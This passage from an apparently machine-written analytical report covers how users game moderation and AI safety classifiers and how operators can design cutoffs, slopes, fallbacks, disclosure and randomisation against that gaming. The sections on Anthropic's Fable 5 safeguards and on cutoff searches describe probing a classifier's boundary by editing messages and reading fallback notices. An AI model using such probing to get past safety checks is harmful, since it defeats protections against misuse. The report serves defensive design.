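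Outside evidence doesn't settle the matter either. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that the company said in September it had found examples where its systems could have been used toward developing biological weapons, which met some scepticism. The article doesn't connect those examples with Fable 5 or its classifier. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, which concerns a version of the next model with looser safeguards, criticises Anthropic for disclosing no independent assessment of that version's chemical and biological risks. The right width for the margin depends on both those risks and how often the classifier misses.

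Fable 5.1 kept the revised biology safeguards, and Anthropic still sends requests about life sciences research and development to its Opus models. The company has since released Fable 5.2, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply for verified access to the same model with different safeguards.

Anthropic also announced about 60% fewer interventions per session from its computer security safeguards for users of its coding tool. Part of that reduction came from a rule change that lets Fable 5.1 look for software vulnerabilities. A drop in interventions can therefore mean that the classifier has improved, that the operator now permits more, or both.

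### Replacing the cliff with a slope

Lowering a cutoff only moves the incentive to game it to comments that score just above the new cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.50, someone whose comment scores 0.51 can still gain a benefit of 10 with an effort of little more than 0.5. A platform can instead reduce the benefit gradually as the score rises, for example by showing the comment to fewer people.

Let V(s) be what an author gets from a comment with score s, and k the cost of lowering the score by one unit. Moving from s to a lower score s′ is worthwhile only if

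V(s′) − V(s) > k × (s − s′)

Nobody has a reason to move if, for every such pair of scores,

(V(s′) − V(s)) ÷ (s − s′) ≤ k

The left side is the rate at which the payoff falls as the score rises, so the payoff may fall no faster than the manipulation cost. A cutoff breaks this condition because the whole payoff disappears at a single score. If the payoff instead falls in a straight line from G to zero over a width w, the rate is G ÷ w, and the condition becomes

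w ≥ G ÷ k

In the example, w must be at least 10 ÷ 50, or 0.20. This equals the user's reach, so an operator that has estimated the reach already knows the slope's minimum width.

The platform could show comments to everyone up to a score of 0.70 and then reduce the audience steadily to nothing at 0.90.

| Starting score | Audience | Author's payoff with the slope | Author's payoff after gaming a cutoff of 0.70 |
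|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 100% | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 75% | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.80 | 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 0.85 | 25% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The last two columns match because the slope gives every author the same net benefit as rewriting to get under the cutoff would, but no one has to rewrite anything. Someone who posts a harmful comment scored at 0.85 is no worse off than under the cutoff, but only a quarter of the audience sees the comment.

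The operator still has to decide where the slope begins. The next table compares the two cutoffs with slopes that start at them, under three assumptions: everyone within reach responds, comments in each affected range score at its midpoint on average, and showing a comment to half the audience does half the harm or half the good. The last column counts every 10 units of harmless authors' effort as 1.

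| Design | Error total | Harmless authors' effort | Combined total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 0.70 | 2,020 | 850 | 2,105 |
| Cutoff at 0.50 | 690 | 2,850 | 975 |
| Slope from 0.70 to 0.90 | 1,355 | 0 | 1,355 |
| Slope from 0.50 to 0.70 | 850 | 0 | 850 |

Each slope has a lower combined total than a plain cutoff at its lower end. But a slope doesn't make up for starting at too high a score. The slope from 0.70 to 0.90 has a higher total than a plain cutoff of 0.50, because it shows many harmful comments to part of the audience.

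Graded consequences depend most on the assumption that content does less harm when fewer people see it. This is probably true of offensive jokes. But a threat can do harm by reaching only its target, and a home address can do harm by reaching one person who wants to hurt whoever lives there. Reducing the audience for such content may leave most of the harm in place, so the operator is better off with a cutoff and a safety margin.

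A slope is also less effective because users differ in how much effort they need to lower a score. Deterring someone whose effort is 20 per unit would take a slope 0.50 wide. On a slope from 0.70 to 0.90, this person can lower a comment's score from 0.85 to 0.70 with an effort of 3 and gain 7.5. The operator has to choose between a slope wide enough to deter skilled users, which would reduce the audience of many harmless comments, and a narrower one that they will continue to game.

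If small edits take almost no effort, no slope will stop them completely. Suppose the effort is 250 times the square of the change in score, as in an earlier example. On a slope 0.20 wide, an author gains most by lowering the score by 0.10, provided the starting score is at least that far above the bottom of the slope. On a slope 0.40 wide, the best change is 0.05. With a cutoff, some authors would lower their scores by as much as 0.20. A slope therefore makes the changes smaller and more uniform, and an operator that knows the typical change could allow for it.

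Many systems can apply only a few different treatments, so their consequences increase in steps rather than along a smooth slope. Each step is a small cutoff. With four steps of 2.5 spaced 0.05 apart, an author whose score is just above a step still has a reason to get under it, but nobody gains by lowering a score by more than 0.05.

### Demotion on Facebook

Meta already reduces the audience of some Facebook posts that it permits. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, says that the size of the reduction can depend on the confidence of its systems' predictions and how often the person has broken the rules before. If the confidence reflects a classifier's score, the reduction changes with the score, either gradually or in steps. The policy covers borderline content such as sexually suggestive poses, profanity, borderline hate speech and gory images. Meta also ranks such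 posts lower for people who prefer not to see them.

If Zuckerberg was right that engagement rises towards the line, demotion first has to cancel that rise. In the earlier example, a video that scored 0.69 earned its creator 10 and one that scored 0.40 earned 4. To remove the reward for making the milder video more provocative, Facebook would have to cut the 0.69 video's audience to about 40% of what it would otherwise be. If earnings rise steadily between the two scores, a video halfway between would keep about 57% of its audience. Applying the whole reduction at a single score would create a new cutoff, and creators would have a reason to stay just below it.

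Heavier demotion for repeat offenders has a similar drawback. If their audience disappears over 0.10 of score instead of 0.20, their payoff falls by 100 per unit of score, twice the cost of lowering the score, which gives them more reason than other people to game the classifier. Meta could avoid this by starting the reduction at a lower score for them and keeping it gradual.

Meta's policy page describes what the company does but gives no results, so it can't show whether creators have moved away from the line. The Facebook study described earlier gives some reason to doubt that they have, since hiding a comment, unlike deleting one, had no significant effect on the commenter's later behaviour. Hiding is different from demotion, and commenters may not have noticed it, but operators still have reason not to assume that a mild consequence will teach people to post milder things. Demotion can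 reduce harm even if nobody learns from it, because fewer people see the post.

A randomised test like the one described earlier could show whether demotion also changes what people post. The platform would have to measure what creators post as well as views, since demotion reduces views whether or not creators respond.

### Human review

A platform can also send uncertain items to human reviewers. Suppose the filter publishes comments below 0.50, blocks those above 0.70 and sends the rest to reviewers, who make the right decision 90% of the time. Whether a comment in the review band is published then depends more on its content than on its score.

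| Comment | Expected payoff from review | Gain from getting under 0.50 | Reach above 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 9 | 0.18 |
| Harmless | 9 | 1 | 0.02 |

People who write harmless comments have little reason to reword them to avoid review, unless the delay bothers them, while people who write harmful ones have almost as much reason to game the lower edge as they had to game the original cutoff. Comments that bunch just under 0.50 are therefore more likely to be harmful than those that bunch under an ordinary cutoff. The incentives reverse at the upper edge. Someone whose harmless comment scores 0.75 can gain 9 by putting in 2.5 units of effort to get it reviewed by a person, but someone whose harmful comment has the same score would gain only 1.

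Reviewing the 620 comments in this band, out of 10,000 in the sample, would take more than 20 hours at two minutes each. Review also helps less with intent, which a reviewer may be no better able to judge than the classifier.

### Fallback to a weaker model

A fallback gives users who don't pass an answer from a weaker model instead of a refusal. This reduces the gain from passing, especially for people who don't need the stronger model. Suppose a student values Fable's answer at 10 and the weaker model's answer at 9. Passing is then worth only 1, and the student's reach is 0.02. Someone who wants dangerous help that only Fable can give gets nothing useful from the weaker model, so passing is still worth 10 and their reach is still 0.20. A fallback therefore spares harmless users much of the burden of a strict cutoff but does little to discourage the people the cutoff is meant to stop.

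When Anthropic sends biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Fable 5.1, the change probably makes little difference to students with general questions but gives professional researchers much weaker help. Opus 5 scored 56.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test, close to Fable 5.1's 60.9%. On a test of scientific research tasks, Opus 5 scored 29.0% and Fable 5.1 scored 52.6%. These are Anthropic's own results, and the tests aren't limited to biology.

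The choice of fallback model also affects the burden of a false positive. At launch, according to HLTH (2026), Fable 5 sent sensitive queries to Claude Opus 4.8. Moving biology queries to the newer Opus 5 presumably reduced that burden, even when the classifier made the same decision. The operator can't make the fallback too capable, because a model that can answer dangerous questions as well as the original would provide no protection.

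The details of a fallback affect how much it disrupts the user. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the conversation stays with the weaker model, Opus, until the user switches back, and the old request may then trigger another fallback. The checks also cover files and search results, so text the user didn't write can trigger a fallback. Opus has its own safety checks and may refuse the request too. Developers who connect to Fable through Anthropic's programming interface get a refusal instead of a switch to Opus unless they have set up a fallback.

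When a fallback is visible, users can see that the classifier reacted to their request. Anthropic advises people who want to return to Fable that editing the earlier message often helps. This is useful to someone whose innocent question set off the classifier, but the same signal would help someone testing where the boundary lies. Anthropic charges for biology requests that the classifier blocks before any answer begins, and says it does so to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. One blocked question costs little, but a search needing thousands of test messages, like the one by Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer, would cost much more. Harmless users also pay when the classifier is wrong. Anthropic says biology was among the categories with the lowest false positive rates as of September 2026, but doesn't give the rates.

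### Holding people at the line

*Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2025) treats a crowd of posts near the cutoff as a sign of success, which is nearly the opposite of how this report has treated it so far, as a problem to remove. The paper considers a harmful trend that pulls people away from what they would otherwise have said, because following it attracts attention. A well-placed cutoff can stop them from following the trend too far, and many of their posts then end up near the cutoff.

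In their model, an author starts with a post x that expresses what they really want to say, and chooses a version z to publish. With a single score, the author's payoff is

(e × z if the post passes, otherwise 0) − c × (z − x)²

where e is the reward for each unit of movement along the trend and c sets the cost of departing from the original. Without a filter, the best choice is x + e ÷ 2c. If e is 100 and c is 250, every author moves up by 0.20. A filter with a cutoff of 0.70 leads to three kinds of response.

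| Author's own post | What they would publish with no filter | What they publish with the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60, because the filter doesn't affect them |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Just under 0.70, the closest they can get to what they want |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | Just under 0.70 if passing is worth the change, otherwise 0.80, which the filter blocks |

With these numbers, the third author tones the post down, because they gain about 70 if it passes and lose only 2.5 by changing it. Someone who would lose much more by changing the post would leave it blocked.

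Ahmadi and colleagues measure "social distortion" as the squared distance between what people wanted to say and what they published. For the author who starts at 0.60, the cutoff reduces this distortion from 0.04 to 0.01. They count distortion only for authors whose original post was permissible, because they consider it a benefit when someone tones down a post that broke the rules.

A cutoff restrains the most people when many of them would naturally post just below it, which can favor a strict cutoff. Suppose that of 10,000 authors, 1,500 would naturally score below 0.20, 6,000 between 0.20 and 0.40, 1,000 between 0.40 and 0.50, 1,000 between 0.50 and 0.70, and 500 above 0.70. A cutoff of 0.40 would hold back 6,000 followers of the trend, compared with 1,000 for a cutoff of 0.70. But the stricter cutoff would also forbid the original posts of 2,500 people instead of 500.

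Ahmadi and colleagues therefore limit the share of users who, after following the trend, would prefer a post that the filter blocks. In the example, that share is 85% with a cutoff of 0.40 and 15% with a cutoff of 0.70, so a limit of 20% would rule out the 0.40 cutoff. With many features, they prove that finding the best filter under such a limit is computationally intractable even for linear filters, so they use an approximate method that adds a penalty for blocking. In tests on artificial data, a larger penalty moved the boundary towards the edge of the distribution, so the filter blocked fewer posts and eventually restrained fewer people. They did not test whether real users respond in this way.

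Their conclusion depends on the score measuring what matters. In the model, a post whose score drops from 0.80 to just under 0.70 has actually moved away from the trend. If the author has only respelled a slur, the score drops but the post's meaning stays the same, and the same cluster of posts just below the cutoff is a sign of failure.

The model also limits the platform to allowing or removing a post. A platform that controls ranking can instead reduce the reward. If demotion cut e from 100 to 50, authors would move by 0.10 instead of 0.20, and the distortion for each would fall from 0.04 to 0.01 without any removals. Demotion would restrain the author at 0.40, whom the cutoff didn't affect, as well as the one at 0.60. But the platform would then be deciding how many people hear opinions it permits, and a count of removed posts wouldn't include that restriction.

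## Deciding what to tell users about the cutoff

If a platform hides its cutoff to deter gaming, honest users also have to guess where it is, and their wrong guesses can make the filter less accurate.

### Five facts an operator can disclose

Secrecy isn't all or nothing. An operator can disclose some of these facts and withhold others.

| Fact | What an honest user gains | What a gaming user gains |
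|---|---|---|
| The rule in words | Knows what to leave out before writing | Learns what to disguise |
| The features the classifier uses | Can object if something irrelevant counts against them | Learns what to change, which helps most if the change is cheap |
| An item's score | Learns how close a blocked comment came to passing, but not what was wrong with it | Learns after each edit whether the edit helped |
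| The cutoff's value | Little, without scores | A target, but no way to aim at it without scores |
| Whether the classifier flagged an item | Can appeal, rephrase or go elsewhere | Gets one yes-or-no answer per attempt |

Stating the rule in words helps honest users most and carries the least risk. Someone who learns that a site forbids threats can leave out the threat, which also removes the harm. The risk of naming the features a classifier uses depends on how hard they are to fake. Google risks little by telling bulk senders that it counts complaints, but publishing the words with the largest weights in a spam filter would show spammers which edits to make.

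Publishing scores is almost the same as publishing the cutoff, because someone who can write drafts with any score they like can locate the cutoff to within 0.01 using only seven drafts. Scores also make it much easier to find a version that passes. The simulated spammer in Lowd and Meek's study needed thousands of test messages because it saw only whether each one passed.

The hardest choice is whether to tell users that their message was flagged, because honest users need to know, but every answer also helps someone who is searching for the boundary. One compromise is to delay the answer. If a spammer has to wait an hour for each result before running the next test, a search of 9,000 messages takes just over a year, although a spammer with many accounts could run some tests at the same time. An hour's delay is usually acceptable for a blog comment, but it's too long for someone in the middle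 of a conversation with an AI model.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Anthropic briefly tried not telling users when it flagged certain requests. In its launch post for Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it named the areas, including biology, in which the system would pass flagged requests to a weaker model, and promised to inform users every time. The system card, the safety document published with the model, described another safeguard that the post left out. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026) reproduces the passage. If someone wanted help with frontier model development, such as building the infrastructure that trains large models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less effective without telling the user. It could alter the prompt, steer the model's internal activity or retrain a small part of the model.

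Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It said it was worried about speeding up other developers whose models might pose similar risks without similar safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models.

Objections began within hours. Goldman (2026) quotes several critics in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that Anthropic was keeping its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging everyone else's. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. In the Interconnects newsletter post *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a researcher who builds open models asks why Anthropic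 didn't use a visible classifier as it had in the other areas. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls Anthropic's reasons for the restriction "fully legitimate" but treats the secrecy as a separate, serious mistake.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises the most important objection for classifier design, which is that users can't report a false positive they don't know about. The company then loses that information and some of the pressure it needs to improve the classifier. The company could also widen the restriction without outsiders noticing. One reader of the post later got a visible fallback while checking possibly faulty mathematics in a published machine learning paper. The answer was so good that the reader wouldn't have known about the switch without the notice.

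The 0.03% estimate also leaves out people who change their behaviour because they might be affected. The post's author had talked to many friends in AI safety research, and almost none could tell whether their work would trigger the safeguard. They were reluctant to use Fable 5 at all.

The case for secrecy is serious because automated methods for getting past a classifier often try many versions of a request and use each result to choose the next. A notice gives them a clear result, which a slightly worse answer doesn't. The post also objects that if silence works so well, Anthropic should have used it for biology and computer security, where misuse could do more harm. Readers disagreed about how long the secret would have lasted. One expected a hostile state to learn the pattern in a few hours, while another doubted that someone who had never seen the full-strength answers could recognise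 the weakened ones. Nobody had tested either claim. But a large organisation could surely detect weakened answers more easily than a student working alone, so the secret would have lasted longest against the people Anthropic had least reason to fear.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days. Willison (2026) quotes its explanation in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can have a narrower target, which had let the company release the model quickly with very few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised.

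According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, flagged requests now trigger the same kind of visible fallback as biology requests. Developers who get a refusal instead of a fallback also get a category that explains the refusal.

A spokesperson told Goldman that because of this openness, users might see more false positives while Anthropic refined the classifiers. Suppose the hidden safeguard affected 300 requests in a million, and a visible one has to stop 1,000 to catch the same harmful requests after people have reworded them. Nearly all of the extra 700 would be harmless. Anthropic hasn't given a figure for this increase. The revised card replaces the 0.03% estimate with a statement that the classifiers shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI development or research.

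Visible safeguards can improve. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports that the computer security safeguards produce fewer false positives than they did when Fable 5 launched, although the company still keeps a wide margin. Complaints from users may have helped, but the card doesn't attribute the improvement to them.

### When secrecy hurts the operator

Anthropic's explanation treats secrecy as a replacement for a safety margin. An operator might be tempted to use both, choosing a cutoff strict enough to withstand gaming and then hiding it as well. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, show that this can backfire. They define

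price of opacity = error rate when users respond to their guess about the classifier − error rate when they respond to the real one

A positive price means that the operator makes more mistakes by hiding the classifier. In the model, the operator chooses a classifier on the assumption that users will know it and respond to it. But users see only a sample of other people's items and the decisions on them. They estimate the classifier from that sample and act as if the estimate were exact.

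Secrecy matters only for people whose outcome it changes. Call their share of all users E. For each of them, secrecy has either turned a right decision into a wrong one or a wrong decision into a right one, so

price of opacity = share made wrong − share made right = E − 2 × share made right

Secrecy can correct only decisions that would have been wrong with a known classifier. The share made right therefore can't exceed the error rate with a known classifier, and the price must be positive if

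E > 2 × error rate with a known classifier

In the running example, the platform can set its cutoff at 0.50 because it expects authors within reach of it to reword their comments. If everyone knows the cutoff, all 620 comments scoring between 0.50 and 0.70 get through after rewording. The filter then makes 290 mistakes in 10,000 comments, letting through 100 harmful ones and blocking 190 harmless ones.

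Now suppose the platform hides the cutoff and users believe it is 0.52, which is 0.02 too high. They lower their scores to just under 0.52, and the filter blocks all 620 comments. These include 50 harmful comments and all 570 harmless ones whose authors the platform was counting on to adapt. Secrecy therefore adds 570 mistakes and removes 50, raising the total from 290 to 810. The price of opacity is 520 in 10,000, or 5.2 percentage points. The condition holds because 620 is more than twice 290.

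The same error helps the platform if the cutoff has no margin. When authors know the cutoff is 0.70, they get 300 extra harmful comments through. If they believe it is 0.72, they stop at scores still above 0.70, and the filter catches their comments.

| Actual cutoff | Users know it | Users believe it is 0.02 higher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2,020 | 690 |
| 0.50 | 690 | 1,010 |

The platform should either publish a cutoff with a margin or hide one without a margin. Both options have the same error total in this example, but if the hidden cutoff of 0.70 leaks, its total nearly triples. The published cutoff of 0.50 doesn't carry that risk because users already know it.

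The direction of users' mistakes also matters. If they believed the 0.50 cutoff was 0.48, most would go slightly further than necessary and pass at an extra cost of 1. Only those who start between 0.68 and 0.70 would wrongly give up. Users who leave themselves some room therefore avoid most of the damage. Ghalme and colleagues' main model leaves out this caution, so it probably overstates the damage among experienced users.

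Tests in *Strategic Classification in the Dark* suggest that the problem can persist even when users have plenty of information. The paper used 20,222 real loan applications from Prosper, a peer-to-peer lending site, and simulated the applicants' responses. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points when applicants learned from few examples, and still about 4 points when each had seen 4,096. The paper acknowledges that the price of opacity can be negative, as it is for the cutoff of 0.70 in the table.

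In one simulated case, the lender would have approved an applicant's original application. But nearly all her contacts on the site had been refused, so she wrongly concluded that she had to change it, and the lender rejected the altered version. Someone posting a harmless comment could make the same mistake by replacing a plain word with an unfamiliar one that the filter scores higher.

People with few contacts had less to learn from and did worse. On a platform, regular members might share tips about the filter that newcomers never hear. *The Disparate Effects of Partial Information in Bayesian Strategic Learning* (2025) examines this kind of inequality among users who weigh new information against their existing beliefs. The gaps between groups depend on those beliefs and on how noisy the operator's information is.

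According to Ghalme and colleagues, the problem arises because an operator that hides its classifier from users can no longer predict what they will do. If it knew what users believed, it could choose a classifier to suit those beliefs. An operator that wants to keep a cutoff secret should therefore find out what users think the cutoff is, for example with the one-attempt tests described earlier.

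### Telling users part of the truth

An operator can also publish a range that contains the cutoff. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) studies this kind of partial disclosure. Everyone starts with the same beliefs about which classifiers the operator might be using, and the real one is among them. The operator may rule out some of the others, but never the real one. Users then update their beliefs and choose the change that maximizes their chance of passing minus its cost. The paper's examples include a technology company that tells job candidates to expect questions about lists and binary trees, and a lender that says it doesn't consider collateral.

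Partial disclosure can be more accurate than either full disclosure or secrecy, because it can give people who deserve to pass enough information to succeed while leaving others too uncertain to try. Suppose the real cutoff is 0.50, a harmless comment scores 0.60, and a harmful one scores 0.68. Each author gains 10 from passing and loses 50 per unit of score reduction. If the platform discloses nothing about the cutoff, both authors consider every value from 0.20 to 0.80 equally likely.

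| What the platform says | Harmless comment at 0.60 | Harmful comment at 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Author leaves it alone, and the filter blocks it | Author leaves it alone, and the filter blocks it |
| The cutoff is between 0.45 and 0.55 | Author lowers it to just under 0.45, and it passes | Author leaves it alone, and the filter blocks it |
| The cutoff is 0.50 | Author lowers it to just under 0.50, and it passes | Author lowers it to just under 0.50, and it passes |

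With the range, both authors would have to get under 0.45 to be sure of passing. That would cost the harmless author 7.5, less than the gain of 10, but it would cost the harmful author 11.5. Stopping partway wouldn't help the harmful author either, because the chance of passing would be too small to make it worthwhile.

The platform could get the same two results by publishing a cutoff of 0.45 and using it. But the range is better for people who never read the announcement. They still face the more lenient cutoff of 0.50, so a harmless comment that scores 0.48 passes without edits. Unlike publishing a distribution and drawing cutoffs from it, announcing a range keeps the actual cutoff fixed.

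Partial disclosure works only if harmful comments start further from the cutoff than harmless ones, or take more effort to change. If a skilled abuser's effort is only 20 per unit, lowering the harmful comment to 0.45 takes 4.6, and it passes. The operator also needs to know what users believed before the announcement. Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best disclosure is computationally intractable for arbitrary beliefs, even when a single number describes each user. They find efficient solutions when users consider all the possibilities equally likely. Real users are unlikely to hold such beliefs, so an operator should test a published range on volunteers before relying on it.

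### The legal argument over secrecy

Companies and governments often tell courts and regulators that they can't explain an algorithm because people would game it. Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg dispute this in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy* (2019). They argue that people can game decision-making algorithms in only a narrow range of situations, even after substantial disclosure, and that a claim of gaming should depend on

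- how closely the features the algorithm uses are tied to what the decision is really about
- how easily people can change those features
- whether the changes lead to wrong decisions.

Text filters are easy to game because words are only loosely tied to harm and anyone can change them. Some edits lead to a wrong decision, such as putting an insult into slang, while others, such as deleting the insult, don't. A complaint rate is more closely tied to harm, harder to change, and less likely to lead to a wrong decision when someone does change it. Cofone and Strandburg are right that gaming doesn't justify secrecy in general, but it is a better reason to withhold a spam filter's word weights than to withhold most of what goes into a loan decision.

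In *The Algorithm Game* (2018), Jane Bambauer and Tal Zarsky look at what happens after people start gaming. The operator responds, people adapt again, and the law can encourage or discourage each move, with mixed effects on accuracy, fairness, efficiency and personal autonomy. These responses complicate any duty to disclose. If a law forced the platform in the running example to publish its cutoff of 0.70, the platform might lower it to 0.50, and harmless authors would have to reword more comments. Lawmakers should therefore consider the cutoff an operator would choose after disclosure as well as the one it uses now.

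### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose a good deal about automated moderation, but it doesn't require them to publish cutoff values or the scores of individual items.

| Provision | What the provider must disclose | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14 | Its moderation policies and tools, including algorithmic decision-making and human review | Everyone, in its terms and conditions |
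| Article 15 | The purposes of its automated moderation, indicators of its accuracy and possible error rate, and any safeguards | Everyone, at least once a year |
| Article 17 | The reasons for a restriction, including any use of automated means, and how to challenge it | The affected user |
| Article 40 | The design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms | Regulators who ask, for the largest platforms and search engines |

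Article 15 exempts most small companies. The largest platforms must also break down their accuracy figures by official EU language, which could reveal a filter that works well in English but badly in Maltese. Regulators could probably get cutoff values under Article 40, since it is hard to explain how a classifier works without them.

Article 17 is the strictest limit on secrecy. It covers demotion as well as removal, so a platform generally has to tell the author when it reduces a post's audience for breaking its rules. The platform is exempt if it has no electronic contact details for the user or if the item is deceptive, high-volume commercial content. Spammers therefore have no right to an explanation of every blocked message, which they could use to search for the cutoff.

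The Act covers services that carry or store other people's content, and it is less clear how far it applies to a chatbot's answers. But notices under the Act give users the decision and the reason for it without the score, and Anthropic adopted a similar approach for Fable 5 after the reversal.

### Choosing what to publish

An operator can decide what to disclose in this order:

1. Publish the rule in words to everyone, with examples that are clearly on one side or the other. Publish error rates too, measured on recent items. They show outsiders how well the filter works without helping anyone edit a message.
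2. Tell affected users that the system restricted their item, which rule it applied and how to appeal. If instant notices would help people search for the boundary, delay them where users can afford to wait. Withhold them altogether only from obvious bulk spam, and check regularly that the spam label is correct.
3. Publish features that are hard to fake, or that people can change only by doing less harm. Keep word weights and individual scores away from people who could use them to test drafts.
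4. Give independent auditors and regulators the cutoff, the scores on both sides of it and the classifier's miss rate on disguised items. They can then check the operator's claims without publishing the details.
5. Choose a cutoff that would work if everyone knew it, and compare it with the best cutoff that depends on secrecy. Publish the first, or a range around it, unless the secret is likely to last long enough to justify the second.

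In the running example, a hidden cutoff of 0.70 that users believe is 0.72 has an error total of 690. Harmless authors also waste about 700 units of effort on changes that don't work. If every 10 units of effort add 1 to the error total, the combined total is about 760. It rises to 2,105 once the cutoff leaks. A published cutoff of 0.50 has a combined total of 975 throughout, so secrecy is better only if it lasts more than about 84% of the time. If the platform uses each cutoff for 30 days, it has to keep the number secret for more than 25 of them.

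Even this overstates the benefit of secrecy, because it assumes that everyone guesses slightly too high, and some users would guess low enough to pass. At the message rate in the Twitch audit, some searches for the cutoff using test messages would take less than a day. An operator shouldn't expect its cutoff to stay secret for 25 days if it can't detect and stop such searches, if the cutoff is a software default, or if customers can see the settings. Secrecy can also fail without a leak. Ghalme and colleagues note that campaigners in Germany collected data from volunteers to work out the secret formula behind the SCHUFA credit score.

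An operator that still chooses to keep the cutoff secret should have a replacement ready, chosen for users who know the cutoff, and track how many comments score on each side of the current one. If comments start to bunch just below 0.70 and a sample shows that many of them are harmful, enough people have probably worked out the cutoff to justify switching to the replacement.

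## Randomising the cutoff

An operator can publish a set of possible cutoffs and how often it uses each one, then draw one at random when someone submits an item. Users know the odds, but they have to choose a version of their item before the draw, without knowing which cutoff it will face.

### A choice between two cutoffs

Suppose blatant spam sells more than subtle spam, so a message that gets through the filter earns the sender 10 times its score. A version that scores just under 0.70 earns about 7, and one that scores just under 0.40 earns about 4. If the filter catches a message, the sender loses 2, perhaps because they have to replace a blocked account. With a fixed cutoff of 0.70, the sender aims just under it.

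Now suppose the operator uses a cutoff of 0.40 for a share q of messages and 0.70 for the rest. The milder version always passes and earns 4. The blatant version passes only when the cutoff is 0.70, so

expected payoff from aiming just under 0.70 = 7 × (1 − q) − 2 × q = 7 − 9q

| How often the cutoff is 0.40 | Payoff from aiming just under 0.70 | Payoff from aiming just under 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
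| Never | 7 | 4 |
| 20% of the time | 5.2 | 4 |
| A third of the time | 4 | 4 |
| Half the time | 2.5 | 4 |

The milder version is the better choice once the operator uses the strict cutoff more than a third of the time. That share would be three sevenths (about 43%) without the penalty of 2 for getting caught, and one ninth with a penalty of 20. An operator that can impose a larger penalty can therefore use the lenient cutoff more often.

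A fixed cutoff of 0.40 would have the same effect on this sender, but it would also block every harmless message that scores between 0.40 and 0.70. If there are 900 of those, the random cutoff blocks slightly more than 300. This reduction in blocked harmless messages is the main reason to randomise.

Randomising the cutoff is worthwhile only if the milder version of a message does less harm. A sender who lowers a message's score from 0.70 to 0.40 by respelling a few words is still sending the same advertisement, so the operator has blocked 300 harmless messages without reducing the harm.

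### Working out the odds

Lisý and colleagues treat the choice of cutoff as a game in which the defender picks a cutoff and the attacker picks how strong an attack to make. A stronger attack gains more if it goes undetected, but the defender catches any attack that is too strong for the cutoff, and the attacker then incurs a penalty. The attacker can also choose not to attack and gain nothing. The defender loses from false positives, from missed attacks by people who never adapt, and from any attack that the adaptive attacker gets through.

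Let r(t) be the reward for an undetected attack of strength t, p the penalty, and D(t) the probability that the cutoff is too strict for that attack. The attacker's expected payoff is

(1 − D(t)) × r(t) − D(t) × p

To remove any reason to attack, the defender has to keep this at or below zero for every t. Setting it to exactly zero and solving for D(t) gives

D(t) = r(t) ÷ (r(t) + p)

With these odds, the attacker is indifferent between attacking at any strength and staying away, and slightly stricter odds would make staying away better. For the spammer whose reward is 10 times the score, the formula gives these probabilities.

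| Score of the spam | Chance of a block needed, with a penalty of 2 | Chance of a block needed, with a penalty of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 33% | 5% |
| 0.40 | 67% | 17% |
| 0.70 | 78% | 26% |

With a penalty of 2, the operator could stop this spammer completely only by blocking a third of the ordinary mail that scores 0.10, which no email provider would accept. The operator can instead settle for milder spam. If it lets the sender earn 4, the same calculation gives D(t) = (r(t) − 4) ÷ (r(t) + p), so the chance of a block is zero at a score of 0.40, 14% at 0.50, 25% at 0.60 and 33% just below 0.70.

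As in the example with two cutoffs, the sender gains nothing by aiming higher than 0.40. But a harmless message that scores 0.50 now has a 14% chance of being blocked instead of 33%. If the 900 harmless messages are spread evenly over the range, the filter blocks about 170 of them instead of 300. More cutoffs help because the operator can match the risk at each score to what the sender would gain there. Lisý and colleagues prove that the best strategy in some games uses infinitely many cutoffs, although a fairly small number does nearly as well.

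Statisticians already randomise between two cutoffs to get a pair of error rates that no single cutoff offers. Lisý and colleagues warn that randomising works differently when attackers respond. An attacker who faces a mixture of 0.40 and 0.70 will aim at one of those two values, and the damage may be quite different from what a single cutoff between them would allow.

### Savings in intrusion detection

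Lisý and colleagues used error rates from a real network intrusion detection system to calculate how much randomising the cutoff would reduce the defender's losses. They assumed that adaptive attackers were as common as those who never adapt, that the strongest attack gained the attacker about 10, and that the penalty for being detected was 2. For 34 detectors, they compared the defender's expected loss under a randomised cutoff with the loss under the best fixed cutoff.

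| Order of play | Average saving | Range |
|---|---|---|
| The defender commits to the odds first, and the attacker sees them | 15% | 5% to 20% |
| Both choose at the same time | 9% | 0.5% to 14% |

The defender does better by revealing the odds, because an attacker who can see them settles on the weakest attack that the defender's cutoffs are designed to allow. When both choose at once, the attacker also randomises, so some attacks are strong. The difference between 15% and 9% is roughly the defender's gain from a believable commitment.

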